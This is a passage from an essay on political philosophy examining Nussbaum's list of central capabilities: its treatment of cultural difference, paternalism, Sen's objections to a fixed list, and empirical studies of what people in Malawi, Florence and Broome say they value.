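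A social contract argument would not necessarily persuade more people than the capabilities approach. The people Rawls imagines choosing principles of justice are free and equal from the start, so his theory, like the capabilities approach, rests on an assumption of equality.

### Objective principles and neutral public reason

A similar problem arises when a country has to decide what the list requires in practice. The Dutch legal philosopher Iris van Domselaar finds Nussbaum's position ambiguous here, and *Public Reason and the Central Human Capabilities* (2025) explains the ambiguity and tries to remove it. Nussbaum presents her principles as correct whatever most people think, but she leaves the details to public reasoning, which must not favour any comprehensive doctrine. Van Domselaar objects that Nussbaum gives no standard for telling whether that reasoning has reached the right answer.

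Her example is prostitution in the Netherlands, where public debate has stressed free choice. Research suggests that many sex workers have suffered sexual abuse, which may cast doubt on how free their choice was. If most citizens dismiss that doubt as moralising, Nussbaum could accept their decision, but then the content of the capability for practical reason depends on opinion. If she instead says that they have misunderstood practical reason, she needs a theory of free choice that many of them reject.

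Some of this openness is deliberate, since Nussbaum wants nations to set thresholds for themselves. People can also criticise a decision by appealing to the list without having a complete theory of moral knowledge. But van Domselaar is right that "reasonable" won't settle such disputes, because two people can respect each other as equals and still disagree about whether a choice was free.

*Public Reason and the Central Human Capabilities*, which appeared in the journal *Philosophies* in September 2025, proposes a procedure for reaching agreement. Its starting point is that outsiders can see which principles are fundamental to a doctrine without believing in it. An atheist, for example, can tell that obedience to God is more basic to a faith than its rules about diet. The procedure then has two rules:

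1. Anyone may propose any moral principle, however controversial, if holders of other doctrines may each add one of equal weight. A principle's weight depends on how fundamental it is within its own doctrine.
2. If two principles contradict each other, one side must persuade the other to revise its principle, or both sides must withdraw theirs.

The article tests whether people with different philosophies can agree on what it means to be "adequately nourished". A follower of Kant wants people to have enough food to act as autonomous agents. A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, may count the exercise of practical reason among the results that matter. Both can agree that everyone should have access to enough food to exercise practical reason.

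The Kantian and the consequentialist agree so easily because the article's consequentialist already values what the Kantian values. Someone who cared only about pleasure would set a different standard. Both doctrines are also secular theories from Western philosophy, so the example is little evidence of whether religions can agree.

Abortion is a harder case. The article imagines a couple whose contraception failed and who do not want the child, although the pregnancy threatens neither the woman's health nor their finances. It suggests that adoption could preserve both the foetus's life and the woman's autonomy, provided that it does not disrupt her plans. But she would still have to go through an unwanted pregnancy, which is the main issue for many defenders of abortion rights, so they would not see adoption as a compromise.

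Equal weight is also less neutral than it sounds. People may be able to rank principles within one doctrine, but that gives them no common scale for comparing doctrines. The article allows participants to present a principle as part of a doctrine they don't hold, so that it carries less weight, and to trade support for one principle now against another later. That looks more like bargaining than like people endorsing shared principles for their own reasons. Bargaining tends to produce the kind of truce Rawls wanted to avoid.

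The procedure helps least with the religious community that gives women equal worth but no vote. One side proposes that only men may govern, because God has commanded it, and the other that all adults have equal political rights. Each side considers its principle fundamental. If neither persuades the other, both must withdraw their proposals, and women lose the guarantee of a vote.

This result would not arise if Nussbaum's list were fixed and the procedure only filled in details, which is mostly how the article presents the proposal. Equal political rights would then be guaranteed from the start, but the procedure could not justify them.

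## Does protecting capabilities rather than functionings leave enough room for cultural difference?

People who disagree about the reasons for a list may still be willing to live under it if it leaves them free to live as they already do. Nussbaum says that pluralism has been on her mind since the beginning, and in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* she describes six ways in which her list allows for it:

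1. The list is revisable, as any society's account of its basic entitlements is.
2. Its items are general, so each country's citizens, legislatures and courts can specify them differently.
3. It is freestanding, so people can endorse it without sharing a religion or a metaphysics.
4. It aims at capabilities, so nobody has to use the opportunities on it.
5. It includes the major liberties that protect dissenters and minorities, such as freedom of speech, association and conscience.
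6. Justifying the list does not license anyone to impose it. Nussbaum would allow military or economic sanctions only in very grave cases involving crimes against humanity.

Most of the room for cultural difference comes from aiming at capability and keeping the wording general. Someone who dislikes an item on the list will want to know what it requires of her and how her own country may interpret it. A promise to revise the list one day, or not to enforce it by invasion, won't help her much.

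### Having an option and not using it

A government that guarantees food prevents starvation without stopping anyone from fasting. It may even help people who fast, since going without food is hardly a religious act for someone who has none. Begon (2017), in *Capabilities for All?*, makes a similar point about a celibate monk, whose celibacy matters to him because he chose it.

Nussbaum's political example is the Amish, a Christian community in the United States that lives largely apart from modern society. As she describes them, they think it wrong to take part in politics but support other citizens' right to vote. Compulsory voting would violate their faith, but they can leave a right to vote unused.

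The political theorist Eric Nelson, whom Begon quotes, raises harder cases. A celibate may believe that sexual satisfaction is sinful, and a Christian Scientist may reject much of Western medicine. Both can decline to use the capability, but they may still have to pay for others to have it. In Nelson's example, someone who disapproves of sex has to fund another person's Viagra. Begon replies that people can see why something matters in other people's lives without wanting it in their own. This reply works less well for someone who thinks sex is sinful than for someone who merely has no use for it, although pacifists similarly have to pay for armies.

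### Customs that depend on a missing option

An option can change how people live even if nobody takes it. In *Creating Capabilities*, Nussbaum writes about Vasanti, a woman in the Indian state of Gujarat whose husband abused her. Her brothers lent her money, but they could have demanded it back or turned her out of the house at any time. A loan from SEWA, an organisation of self-employed women, made her secure enough not to return to her husband. Nussbaum adds that owning land can also protect a woman by giving her somewhere to go. Being able to leave changes a wife's marriage even if she stays, because her husband knows that she could go. A custom of obedience that lasted only because women could not leave will probably not survive once they can.

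Nussbaum can accept that loss because the custom survived by denying one side a choice, and she assigns capabilities to individuals first and to groups only derivatively.

Some customs are harder to dismiss because nearly everyone values them, yet they fail once a few people opt out. For example, all the shops in a town might close for a weekly day of rest. If traders gain the right to open that day, one will do so and take customers from the others, who then have to open too. The day of rest disappears even though most of the traders wanted to keep it.

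Nothing on Nussbaum's list obviously gives traders that right, so the town could keep its closing law, but it would have to treat minorities fairly. Nussbaum objects to a system in which Christians have their holy day free but employers can fire Jews and Seventh-day Adventists for refusing to work on Saturdays.

A town that accepted Nussbaum's list of central capabilities could not use the law to make everyone worship together, because the list includes freedom of conscience. Nussbaum argues that anyone who values pluralism has to treat such liberties as non-negotiable. This is convincing if pluralism means that individuals may live differently from their neighbours. But some communities want to remain different from the rest of the world by keeping their own members alike, and under the list they may not use the law to do so.

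### Children have to go to school

Nussbaum does sometimes require functioning. She thinks a government must treat people with respect, and may not charge them a penny for respectful treatment and humiliate those who don't pay. She would also prohibit slavery, even when people agree to it by contract. She defends compulsory schooling because children need an education to have the central capabilities as adults.

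Schooling causes the most difficulty for cultural difference, because children attend school at the age when they would learn their community's way of life. Amish children usually leave school at about fourteen and learn farming and household work from adults. Wisconsin required attendance until sixteen, and its courts fined three Amish fathers who had withdrawn their children. An expert witness testified that compulsory high school could destroy the Old Order Amish community. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court ruled for the fathers on grounds of religious freedom.

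On Nussbaum's reasoning, the school-leaving age should depend on what a fourteen-year-old needs in order to have all ten capabilities later. Her list calls for education beyond literacy and basic mathematics and science, and it includes critical reflection about one's life and the right to seek work on equal terms with others. The Court saw no evidence that people who left the Amish became a burden on society for lack of schooling, but not being a burden is a lower standard. A young woman might support herself by cleaning houses and still have no realistic way of becoming a nurse. Nussbaum's principle therefore seems to favour schooling until sixteen, unless the Amish can provide something equivalent at home. She lists the right to homeschooling among the unclear cases, so she might leave the matter to ordinary politics.

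An Amish adult can decline to vote all his life, so having the right to vote does his community no harm. Two more years of compulsory school, however, could lead many of its young people to leave. This doesn't show that the children should stop school at fourteen, since they will live with the result. In Wisconsin v. Yoder, Justice William O. Douglas, who dissented in part, thought the Court should have considered what the children wanted. If a woman stays with the Amish at twenty when she could have gone elsewhere, staying is her own choice, just as fasting is for someone who could eat. But a state that makes sure she could have gone elsewhere also affects whether the Amish survive, even if it aims only at capability for adults.

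Medical treatment raises the same problem. Nussbaum rules out destroying children's capabilities, so presumably parents could not refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child, whatever their religion taught.

### One item, two laws

Local realization is the specific form a society gives to a capability stated in general terms. Nussbaum suggests that a right to free speech that suits Germany might be too restrictive in the United States. Germany makes Holocaust denial a crime, while American law generally protects it. Citizens of both countries may criticise their government, so both countries can claim to protect the capability. It seems reasonable for Germany's history to count in favour of a stricter law.

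Thresholds can vary too. In *Creating Capabilities*, Nussbaum advises lawmakers and judges to set them at a level that is ambitious but not utopian. If the level is too high, no country can reach it, and if it is too low, people get less than their dignity requires.

This flexibility makes agreement easier, but it also means people have agreed to less. For example, Nussbaum's list includes "choice in matters of reproduction" under bodily integrity. Suppose one country lets a woman end a pregnancy on request during the first three months. Another bans abortion unless her life is in danger, but provides free contraception and punishes rape within marriage, so that women can choose whether to conceive. Legislators in both countries could sincerely vote for Nussbaum's wording, even though the same abortion could be legal in the first country and a crime in the second.

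Nussbaum accepts that her approach leaves this question open. Yet she complains that talk of rights "can give the illusion of agreement where there is deep philosophical disagreement". General wording about reproductive choice can give the same illusion.

A country that sterilises women against their will violates the item on either reading. People can therefore agree about the worst treatment and still disagree about abortion, which is one of the questions where religions and cultures most need guidance if they are to live under the same list.

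The more specific parts of the list are harder to agree on. The item on affiliation, for example, requires non-discrimination on the basis of sexual orientation as well as race, sex, caste and religion. If Nussbaum had written only "non-discrimination" and left the details to each country, more governments would have accepted the item, but it would have protected fewer people.

Local realization also lets nations decide how to specify the items on the list, and a nation may contain many cultures. Legislatures and courts make most of these decisions, so the Amish live under school laws that other Americans write. A majority could interpret a general item to suit itself, in which case a minority would be better off with a more detailed list. Nussbaum intends this latitude for democracies, so a ruler who allows no elections cannot simply claim that his version of free speech is the local one.

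### Perfectionism and paternalism

Even a government that doesn't require people to exercise their capabilities must still choose which ones to protect. Deneulin (2002) argues in *Perfectionism, Liberalism and Paternalism in Sen and Nussbaum's Capability Approach* that policies based on the approach cannot avoid promoting one conception of the human good. This is a charge of perfectionism, the view that the state may act on a particular account of the good life. Critics often also call such policies paternalist, meaning that the state interferes with people for their own good because it does not trust them to look after their own interests.

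A policy can be perfectionist without being paternalist. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined a man who would rather have help building a temple than be decently fed. Nussbaum's list entitles him to food and freedom of worship, but not to a temple. A government that follows the list therefore acts on a view about which needs matter most, as Deneulin argues, but the man may still refuse the food.

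He has some reason to complain. But a government that paid for whatever each person wanted most would owe more to people with expensive projects and less to people who had learned to want little. A government with a limited budget has to judge some needs more urgent than others, and it can do so without judging his temple worthless.

The charge of paternalism is stronger when a government requires people to exercise a capability. Nussbaum treats such requirements as exceptions. In *Capability Paternalism*, Claassen (2014) studies her exceptions and derives five categories in which a capability theory can hardly avoid promoting functioning.

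Nussbaum has narrowed her exceptions over time. In *Women and Human Development*, as Begon recounts, she allowed that governments might sometimes promote functioning in health, affiliation, dignity and practical reason. She also thought they could often stop adults from permanently giving up a major capability. By 2011 she rejected policies that make adults live healthily and left hard drugs and risky sports largely to the political process. Her later view is considerably less paternalist, although a majority can still pass paternalist laws on any question she leaves to politics.

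Carter (2014), in *Is the Capability Approach Paternalist?*, thinks that capability theorists waver because they emphasise capabilities to avoid paternalism, then return to functionings to avoid fetishism, which is valuing opportunities regardless of what people get from them. Carter argues that all traces of paternalism disappear only if we also value freedom "non-specifically", regardless of what it is a freedom to do. According to Begon, Carter would as far as possible give a disabled person cash instead of an operation to restore basic mobility.

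The person could then spend the cash on a violin. Begon objects that justice entitles people to particular capabilities, not to the price of a Stradivarius. This seems right, because others owe the person help because of the disability, and it is hard to see why they would owe the same amount for a violin. Cash also can't buy capabilities that depend on laws and public institutions, such as a vote. Carter's proposal leaves more room for different ways of living, but it does so by giving up the idea that people have a special claim on others for some opportunities.

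### Control over a part of life

Begon tries to keep the special claim without singling out particular functionings. She argues that some people cannot perform a functioning on Nussbaum's list and do not miss it. Asexual people feel no sexual desire, so nobody can give them a real opportunity for sexual satisfaction. Some autistic people have difficulty with the social interaction and empathy that Nussbaum describes under affiliation, and many of them do not want a cure.

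A government could offer both groups treatment and let them refuse. Begon objects to justifying the offer by saying that a dignified life requires the missing functioning, because this insults people who live well without it. She compares two ways a government could justify religious freedom to an atheist. It could say that worship is essential to a dignified life, or that everyone should have the opportunity to worship because it is part of some reasonable people's lives. The atheist can accept the second justification without agreeing that his own life lacks something.

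Nussbaum gives a partial answer in *Creating Capabilities*. She says that people keep their dignity even in conditions unworthy of it, and she compares that dignity to a promissory note that nobody has honoured. The fault then lies with society, not the person. But this answer doesn't cover asexuality, because a lack of sexual desire is not a wrong that society has done to anyone.

Begon therefore proposes that people should have control over certain domains of life. "Opportunities for sexual satisfaction" would become control over sexual expression, which a celibate person can want as much as anyone. Deaf people would have a claim to interpreters, visible traffic signals, education in a suitable medium and, if they wanted them, cochlear implants. This matters for cultural difference because many deaf people see themselves as members of a culture with its own language.

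One objection to Begon's proposal is that it assumes the value of autonomy. A religious conservative may agree that sexuality is important but deny that people should make their own choices about it. Begon replies that she is amending a liberal theory and will not defend liberalism to people who reject it. She adds that people may use their control to adopt a way of life that involves little choice. That helps a conservative who wants to follow strict rules himself, but not one who wants his community to enforce them. Her version can win over many of the people whom Nussbaum's wording excludes because of their bodies or minds, but it does much less for communities that reject individual choice.

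Begon's proposal might also allow too much. She accepts that adults could choose to have a healthy limb amputated or to undergo genital cutting, which Nussbaum would ban even for consenting adults. Begon says Nussbaum would have to drop that ban if she had meant control all along.

Consent is harder to judge than Begon's argument suggests. Suppose men in a community will marry only women who have undergone genital cutting, and an unmarried woman there has no way to support herself. She may agree to the procedure without physical force, but she has little control over her body. To have real control, she would need other options, such as paid work or her own land, and providing those could change the custom too.

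## Should there be a fixed list at all?

Begon would reword Nussbaum's list but still keep a list. Sen has never supplied one, which Nussbaum considers a serious gap in his work. He holds back on principle, and in *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason* (Sen, 2004) he warns against a "fixed and final" list.

### Sen's case against a final list

Sen accepts lists of capabilities but rejects a single list that theorists draw up without public discussion and then treat as complete for every purpose. He has named many capabilities that matter, such as being well nourished, moving around and taking part in public life, and he expects some basic ones to appear on every list in every society. In 1989 he helped the economist Mahbub ul Haq design the Human Development Index (HDI), which uses a very short list because it had to rely on existing statistics. He also calls Nussbaum's use of a list for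 minimal rights "extremely useful".

Sen (2005) points out in *Human Rights and Capabilities* that leaving a capability off a fixed, final list gives it zero weight in every assessment, whatever its purpose. Yet someone measuring poverty needs different items from someone specifying human rights.

Social conditions also change. When India became independent in 1947, it made sense to concentrate on elementary education and basic health, and not to worry much about whether everyone could communicate across the country. The internet has since made such communication important to all Indians. This example is a weaker objection to Nussbaum's list than it seems, because her items are so general. Internet access could count as a new means to capabilities already on the list, such as affiliation and free expression.

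Sen's better example is what people have learned from feminist economists, who drew attention to freedoms that others had barely recognised, such as not having to accept a fixed family role and not being belittled in everyday speech. These freedoms had gone unrecognised because people overlooked them, not because circumstances had since changed, and a list fixed in 1950 would probably have left them out.

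Even a complete list would leave open how much each item should count. A government that ranked nourishment strictly above shelter would have to prefer the tiniest improvement in people's diet to decent housing for everyone. Sen thinks the right weights depend on circumstances. Food comes first when people are dying of hunger, but shelter may matter more where most people eat well and many sleep outdoors. He wants people to settle such questions by public reasoning, meaning open discussion in which they give and examine reasons.

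Nussbaum doesn't rank her ten capabilities because she thinks justice requires all of them. She accepts that a government may have to set priorities temporarily, but her list doesn't help it choose them.

### Nussbaum's case for committing to content

Nussbaum had argued a year earlier that a society cannot simply promote freedom, because freedoms conflict. If rich people may give as much as they like to political campaigns, other people's votes are worth less. If landowners may keep all their land, the government cannot give any of it to the poor. To choose between such freedoms, a government needs a view about which ones matter.

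Some freedoms are trivial. Motorcyclists might pay more for the freedom to ride without a helmet than many citizens would pay for the right to vote, but Nussbaum thinks that, of the two, justice requires only the right to vote. Other freedoms are bad, such as a factory's freedom to pollute heavily or an employer's freedom to reject applicants because of their race.

Sen answered this argument at a public discussion in Bielefeld, Germany, in July 2001. He said that freedom is always good in itself, although people can use it badly. He compared it to male strength, which is good even though men can use it to beat women.

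Nussbaum replies that this depends on which freedom one means. Some freedoms, such as the freedom to hang out a sign saying "No Blacks here", include an injustice by definition. This seems right. Unlike strength, which we can describe without mentioning a victim, the freedom to discriminate includes the wrong in its description, so it has no innocent version for people to misuse.

Sen could also answer that he usually writes about the lives people "have reason to value", and nobody has good reason to value excluding others because of their race. Wells (2013) argues in *Reasoning About Development* that Nussbaum misunderstands Sen here. On his reading, she takes Sen's "freedom" to mean the absence of interference, which she associates with neoliberalism, while Sen also means access to valuable ways of living. This reading makes Sen's view more plausible, but someone still has to judge which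 reasons are good, since the employer presumably thinks his own are.

Nussbaum's main worry is that if each nation decides for itself what it owes its citizens, critics have no basis for objecting when the majority decides badly. Many traditional ideas of justice made women second-class citizens, and the people who held them thought this perfectly fair. She applies the same argument to rich countries, and says the United States isn't right to deny a fundamental right to health care just because it chooses to.

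### How far apart are they?

Sen and Nussbaum disagree less than they appear to. Sen objects to a list that is complete, permanent and suitable for every purpose. Nussbaum claims none of this for hers, which is open to revision and has two stated purposes, comparing quality of life and setting out basic political principles. She also points out that Sen writes about health, education and political liberty as if they were non-negotiable.

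In *Critiques and Debates*, a chapter of her book on the capability approach, the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns thinks that much of the dispute comes from confusing the approach in general with the particular theories people build with it. The general approach cannot have one list, because people use it for too many things. Nussbaum's demand for a list is strongest for a theory of justice, which is one of the particular theories. So even if Sen is right that no list suits every purpose, that doesn't show that a theory of justice can do without one.

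Nussbaum and Sen still disagree about what justifies including an item on the list. Nussbaum thinks a good philosophical argument can justify an entitlement before the public accepts it. Sen thinks the justification depends on whether the entitlement would survive open and informed discussion.

Public reasoning, as Sen understands it, demands much more than a majority vote. If the men of a country decided among themselves that girls don't need schooling, Sen could object as firmly as Nussbaum, because a debate without women is not open. He also wants public reasoning to cross borders. Following Adam Smith, he argues that people judge their own customs better when they try to see them from a distance, as others would, and he recommends this to Americans who support capital punishment as well as to the Taliban.

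Sen faces a harder case if women take part, everyone is well informed, and most people still vote against schooling for girls. He could say that a better discussion would have reached a different result. But if the result is his only evidence that the discussion was bad, he must already have a view about what society owes girls. Nussbaum can state her view directly, though she still has to defend it to people who have just heard the arguments and rejected them.

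Nussbaum's promise to revise the list also raises a problem. She doesn't say who decides when a criticism has succeeded, and so far she has made the changes herself. The list is therefore not permanently fixed, but revision by its author is not yet the public participation that Sen has in mind.

### Who should draw up the list?

Robeyns takes a middle position. Robeyns (2003), in *Sen's Capability Approach and Gender Inequality*, rejects a definitive list but proposes five criteria for anyone who has to draw one up:

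1. State the list explicitly and defend it.
2. Explain and justify the method that produced it.
3. Make it as abstract or as specific as its purpose requires.
4. For research or policy, start with an ideal list, and only then cut it down to what the data or the politics allow.
5. Include everything important, and avoid items that reduce to one another.

She then used the criteria to make a list for studying gender inequality in Western societies. Existing studies showed that women were worse off than men on some of the list's dimensions and better off on a few others. A single measure such as income could have hidden this mixed result.

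The criteria make a researcher's biases easier to spot because she has to show how she arrived at her list. But they don't specify what is important, so two careful researchers could follow all five and still produce different lists.

Claassen thinks philosophers should have a larger role in choosing the capabilities. In *Making Capability Lists* (2011), he argues that leaving the choice to democracy requires a philosophical theory of what makes a procedure democratic. That theory will probably include some capabilities, since people can't take part as equals if, for example, they lack information or fear violence. A democracy must therefore guarantee certain capabilities before holding the discussion that is supposed to select them.

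Claassen also denies that philosophers who write lists are trying to bypass democracy. He sees such a philosopher as a citizen making a proposal that other citizens may reject. He adds that philosophers who connect their lists to real debates and other evidence may, ironically, attract more political complaints. This is plausible, because a philosopher who reports what people want can seem to be speaking on their behalf.

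Claassen's argument about democracy is strong, but it supports a shorter list than Nussbaum's. A citizen needs safety, some education and free speech to deliberate, but doesn't obviously need play or contact with nature. One could therefore fix the capabilities that public reasoning requires and let citizens use it to choose the rest.

In *Democracy, Philosophy, and the Selection of Capabilities* (2017), Morten Byskov suggests that Claassen's side overestimates how much philosophy is needed for selecting capabilities, but that democrats should take up the problems philosophers raise. Philosophers could then help improve the democratic process, for instance by asking whether deprivation has lowered what some participants think they can demand.

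### Does Sen's procedure favour autonomy?

*Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'* (Jansson, 2016) argues that Sen's procedure, which leaves the content of the list open, isn't neutral either, though it may look more tolerant because nobody has to accept a philosopher's view of what matters.

Sen worries about adaptive preferences, and also that everyone sees the world from a limited position. The sun and the moon, for example, look the same size from the earth, and people need further information to correct that impression. Sen thinks people similarly need to hear from others in different positions before they can judge what is just. So he asks people to test their values in discussion and to keep, change or drop those values for reasons of their own.

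According to Jansson, Sen's procedure assumes from the start that personal autonomy and the capabilities people need to think critically are good for them, though no public discussion selected these values. It also rules out the possibility that someone could find out what is worth valuing by following her grandmother, a tribal leader or a religious text.

Sen could reply that a person is autonomous whenever she endorses her own preferences on reflection, whatever they are. Jansson's counterexample is a prisoner in the film *Life of Brian* who thinks that his torturers are splendid and that he deserves his punishment. The prisoner might well endorse these attitudes on reflection, but Sen would surely want to say that something has gone wrong. Sen therefore needs a fuller idea of autonomy that takes account of the conditions in which people form their preferences. Jansson thinks Sen should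 admit that he relies on autonomy, not give it up.

She is right about the self-examination that Sen asks of individuals. Her argument is weaker against public reasoning about policy. A devout woman can obey her church in her own life and still discuss what her town should spend on schools.

A fixed list may leave more room for religion than Sen's approach does. Some believers may object to the item on critical reflection, but Nussbaum doesn't ask them to endorse freedom as a general good. A believer can read the list and see exactly what Nussbaum is asking her to accept.

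### Does Sen have a theory to complete?

All this assumes that Sen was building a capability theory, which still lacks a list. Baujard and Gilardone (2015) argue in *Sen is not a capability theorist* that he wasn't. They quote an interview in which he thumped the table and said, "I'm not a capability theorist!"

"Sen Is Not a Capability Theorist" defines a capability theory of justice as one that specifies which capabilities count and how to combine everyone's capabilities into a judgement about society. Sen refuses to do either. The paper argues that he introduced capabilities mainly to show that utility and Rawls's primary goods were poor measures of how people are doing. He said in his 1979 lecture that this criticism would stand even if people rejected his own proposal. Capabilities could also be a better measure than utility without being the best one.

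On this interpretation, Sen cares most that people help decide how their own lives are assessed. Baujard and Gilardone imagine an official whose list includes having a job but not caring for a sick mother. The resulting policies push people towards employment, whatever they think of the list. Baujard and Gilardone argue that this is paternalist, but would not be if those people had helped decide what went on the list.

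Taking part in choosing the list helps, but it doesn't remove the problem. A woman who argued for including care and lost the vote still has to live with a policy that leaves out the care work she does all day.

Baujard and Gilardone also suggest that public reasoning could lead people to choose a measure other than capabilities, such as a mixture of freedom and utility. This is hard to reconcile with Sen's warnings about contentment, since people who have learned to be satisfied with very little might choose a measure that makes them look well off. Sen also says in the 2005 article that capabilities would serve better than primary goods in the part of Rawls's theory about distributing advantages, but that a theory of justice needs other information too, such as whether procedures are fair. Capabilities therefore seem to have a lasting place in his view of justice, though they are only part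 of it.

If so, Nussbaum can't fault Sen for leaving a capability theory unfinished. She can still ask what he would say to a majority that votes against schooling for girls.

### One capability, three purposes

The ability to get around, which Sen discussed in 1979, shows how much the purpose of a list matters. A researcher comparing poverty in a hundred countries needs the same items everywhere, because a government that chose its own could leave out whatever it does badly. She also needs figures from every country. If few countries measure how well disabled people can get around, she will have to leave that ability out, as the HDI does. On Robeyns's criteria, she should include it in her ideal list and explain why she dropped it from the final one, so that nobody thinks she considered it unimportant.

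People writing a constitution need guarantees that a future majority cannot easily remove, worded generally enough for courts to apply to new cases, rather than comparable statistics. Nussbaum designed her list for this kind of task. One item on it is being able to move about freely. Because people must have a real opportunity to do this, a country may fall short for years, but that is no reason to leave the guarantee out. Nussbaum (2014) remarks that no nation fully meets the demands of her list or of its own constitution.

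Suppose a town can afford either ramps for its shops or an evening minibus for disabled residents. Getting around matters on Nussbaum's list, but the list is no help in choosing between the two. The residents may know that they can already get their shopping delivered and that they miss seeing friends after dark. For policies like this one, Sen would let the people affected decide which capabilities count. Their list might include getting home after ten at night, which would be too specific for a constitution.

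The residents who come to the meeting may not speak for everyone, though. Someone with a severe intellectual disability may need a companion more than a ramp or a minibus, and someone like Sesha Kittay cannot argue for one. If the constitution guarantees her the ability to get around, the residents can choose how to provide it but cannot spend the whole budget on themselves.

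## What do people list when they are asked what they value?

Since the late 1990s several researchers have asked people what matters in their lives and made lists from the answers, which is a small-scale version of what Sen recommends for whole societies. These answers cannot justify Nussbaum's list, but she also expects people of many cultures to come to accept it, and what people say they value now is some evidence of whether they will.

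### Malawi, Florence and Broome

The closest comparison with Nussbaum comes from Mchinji, a district of Malawi where most people live by subsistence farming. Greco, Skordis-Worrall and colleagues (2015), in *What is a good life?*, held 15 group discussions there with 129 women, whom they picked at random from those who had given birth in the previous year. A moderator asked what a good life meant to them, what makes life good or bad, and which opportunities, freedoms and choices they valued. At the end the moderator invited each group to agree on what mattered. The researchers then sorted the answers under six headings:

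- Physical strength: doing physical work, having enough food, avoiding disease and spacing births.
- Inner wellbeing: peace of mind, control over personal matters, freedom from oppression, living without shame, knowledge and good conduct.
- Household wellbeing: freedom from domestic violence, control over money, a decent house, caring for children and husband, and educating the children.
- Community relations: safety in the village, joining groups, avoiding discrimination, being respected and having access to services.
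- Economic security: owning assets, business opportunities, safety nets and coping with shocks.
- Happiness: being happy and satisfied with life.

Many of the women's reasons were practical. They valued health largely because a weak person cannot farm, and respect partly because people help those they respect. One said that the goodness of life is having money to buy fertilizer. Another put good conduct above health, saying that someone who has food and peace of mind but behaves like a brute is "good for nothing".

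Biggeri, Libanora and colleagues (2006), in *Children Conceptualizing their Capabilities*, interviewed 104 delegates to a world congress on child labour in Florence in 2004. The delegates were 11 to 17 years old, and more than half had worked. Interviewers asked which opportunities are most important for a child to have, without suggesting any answers. Education was the most common answer, given by 89% of the children, followed by love and care (48%), leisure (35%), and life and physical health (30%).

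The Yawuru are the traditional owners of the land and sea around Broome, in the north of Western Australia. Bankwest Curtin Economics Centre's *Community Wellbeing from the Ground Up* (2016) describes a project led by Mandy Yap and Eunice Yu, who is Yawuru. They first interviewed Yawuru women and men about what it means to live well. Focus groups chose possible measures of wellbeing from the interviews, and the community discussed and refined them. The team then surveyed 156 adults.

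Yawuru people often explained a good life through *liyan*, a person's inner state, which depends on relations with family, community and "country" (ancestral land and sea). *Mabu liyan* means good liyan. A 70-year-old woman said bad liyan "catches and it spreads" from one person to another. Someone else said people felt very low because the blood cockles they used to gather had disappeared. The broad themes of the interviews were family, country, culture, community, health, standard of living, safety, respect, and rights and recognition. But Yap and Yu report in *Mabu liyan* that they found no single conception of living well among the Yawuru.

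### Coca-Cola and the scent of roses

*Sen's Capability Approach and the Many Spaces of Human Well-being* (Clark, 2005) draws on 1998 interviews with 157 people in South Africa. About half lived in Wallacedene, a township outside Cape Town, and the rest in Murraysburg, a remote village. Interviewers began with open questions about the most important aspects of a good life, and later asked people to assess particular goods and activities that the researchers had chosen in advance.

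People's reasons for valuing everyday goods went well beyond basic needs. They drank Coca-Cola mainly because they enjoyed it, though many also valued it as a clean, safe drink. They wanted good clothes to look presentable, and younger people wanted to be fashionable and attractive. Most of those who valued playing sport confirmed that status and prestige were among their reasons. Television helped people relax and forget their worries, and a surprisingly large number said they learned from it.

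An earlier article on the South African research, *Concepts and perceptions of human well-being* (2003), concludes that most people seem to share a vision of development that broadly fits the capabilities Nussbaum and Sen defend. Clark agrees that most people would probably endorse most of these capabilities. But he objects that such accounts omit many other things people value, and he wants the capability approach to give more room to pleasure, excitement, pride and other states of mind.

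In *Valuing Freedoms* (2002), Alkire asks what changes people value when a development project comes to them. She developed a participatory procedure for identifying these changes and tried it on three Oxfam activities in Pakistan: goat-rearing, female literacy and rose cultivation. She wants economists to take seriously things like friendship, being able to buy milk and shoes, and the scent of summer roses. An evaluator who counted only the income from the roses would miss their scent. But people asked about a project's effects may not mention something important that the project left unchanged, so their answers aren't a complete list of what they value.

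### How the answers compare with the ten central capabilities

The studies in Malawi, Florence and Broome each produced a broad list. Some of their items could go in more than one row of this table:

| Central capability | Women in Malawi | Child delegates | Yawuru adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life | No separate item | Life and physical health | No separate item |
| Bodily health | Food, avoiding disease, spacing births, a decent house | Life and physical health; shelter | Health; standard of living |
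| Bodily integrity | Safety at home and in the village; spacing births | Bodily integrity and safety; mobility | Safety |
| Senses, imagination and thought | Knowledge | Education | Connection to culture |
| Emotions | Peace of mind | Love and care; mental well-being | Good liyan |
| Practical reason | Control over personal matters | Control over one's time and projects | Control over one's life |
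| Affiliation | Respect; joining groups; living without shame | Social relations; respect | Family; community; respect |
| Other species | Not named | Not named (nearest: a pleasant environment) | Connection to country |
| Play | Rest and fun, mentioned but not a separate item | Leisure | Fishing and hunting, also valued as food and culture |
| Control over one's environment | Owning assets; business opportunities | Participation | Rights; a say over land and sea |
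| No item of its own on Nussbaum's list | Coping with shocks; good conduct; caring for husband and children; happiness | Freedom from exploitation | Liyan as something people share |

Health, safety, learning, close relationships and respect appear in all three columns. Some control over one's own life also appears in all three, though critics might expect to find it only in liberal societies. Women in Malawi wanted to be able to visit relatives or attend a funeral without needing a husband's consent. They used the word *ufulu*, which means both "freedom" and "right".

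Concern for other species is the item people seldom name. People in Malawi did mention animals, but as something a woman can sell when she runs out of money. Only the Yawuru put the natural world near the centre of a good life, and they connect it to ancestry, food and obligations to family. Their view includes much more than Nussbaum's "living with concern for animals, plants and nature".

Political participation also gets little support. The women in Malawi did not mention it, and only 14% of the children named participation or access to information. The Yawuru want a say over their land and sea, but they want it collectively, as a people, which is different from an individual right to vote.

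Coping with shocks seems the most important thing missing from Nussbaum's list. A farmer may have enough food this year and still live in fear of the next drought. Nussbaum could reply that security is part of every item on her list, because an opportunity is hardly real if one bad harvest would end it. That seems a good answer, but a government that read only the list might not think of crop insurance.

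Her reasons for leaving out status are better. People gain status by ranking above others, so no society could guarantee everyone a high position. A society can guarantee everyone equal standing, but that is already part of affiliation.

Good conduct is harder to match to one of Nussbaum's central capabilities. Greco and colleagues associate it with practical reason, which involves forming a conception of the good. But the women's word for it, *khalidwe*, describes someone who behaves virtuously within the community's norms and has earned its respect. A woman who used practical reason to decide that one of those norms was wrong would be exercising a central capability, but her neighbours would probably think she was failing in good conduct. Grouping the two together makes the women's list look more like Nussbaum's than it is.

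### What the question does to the answer

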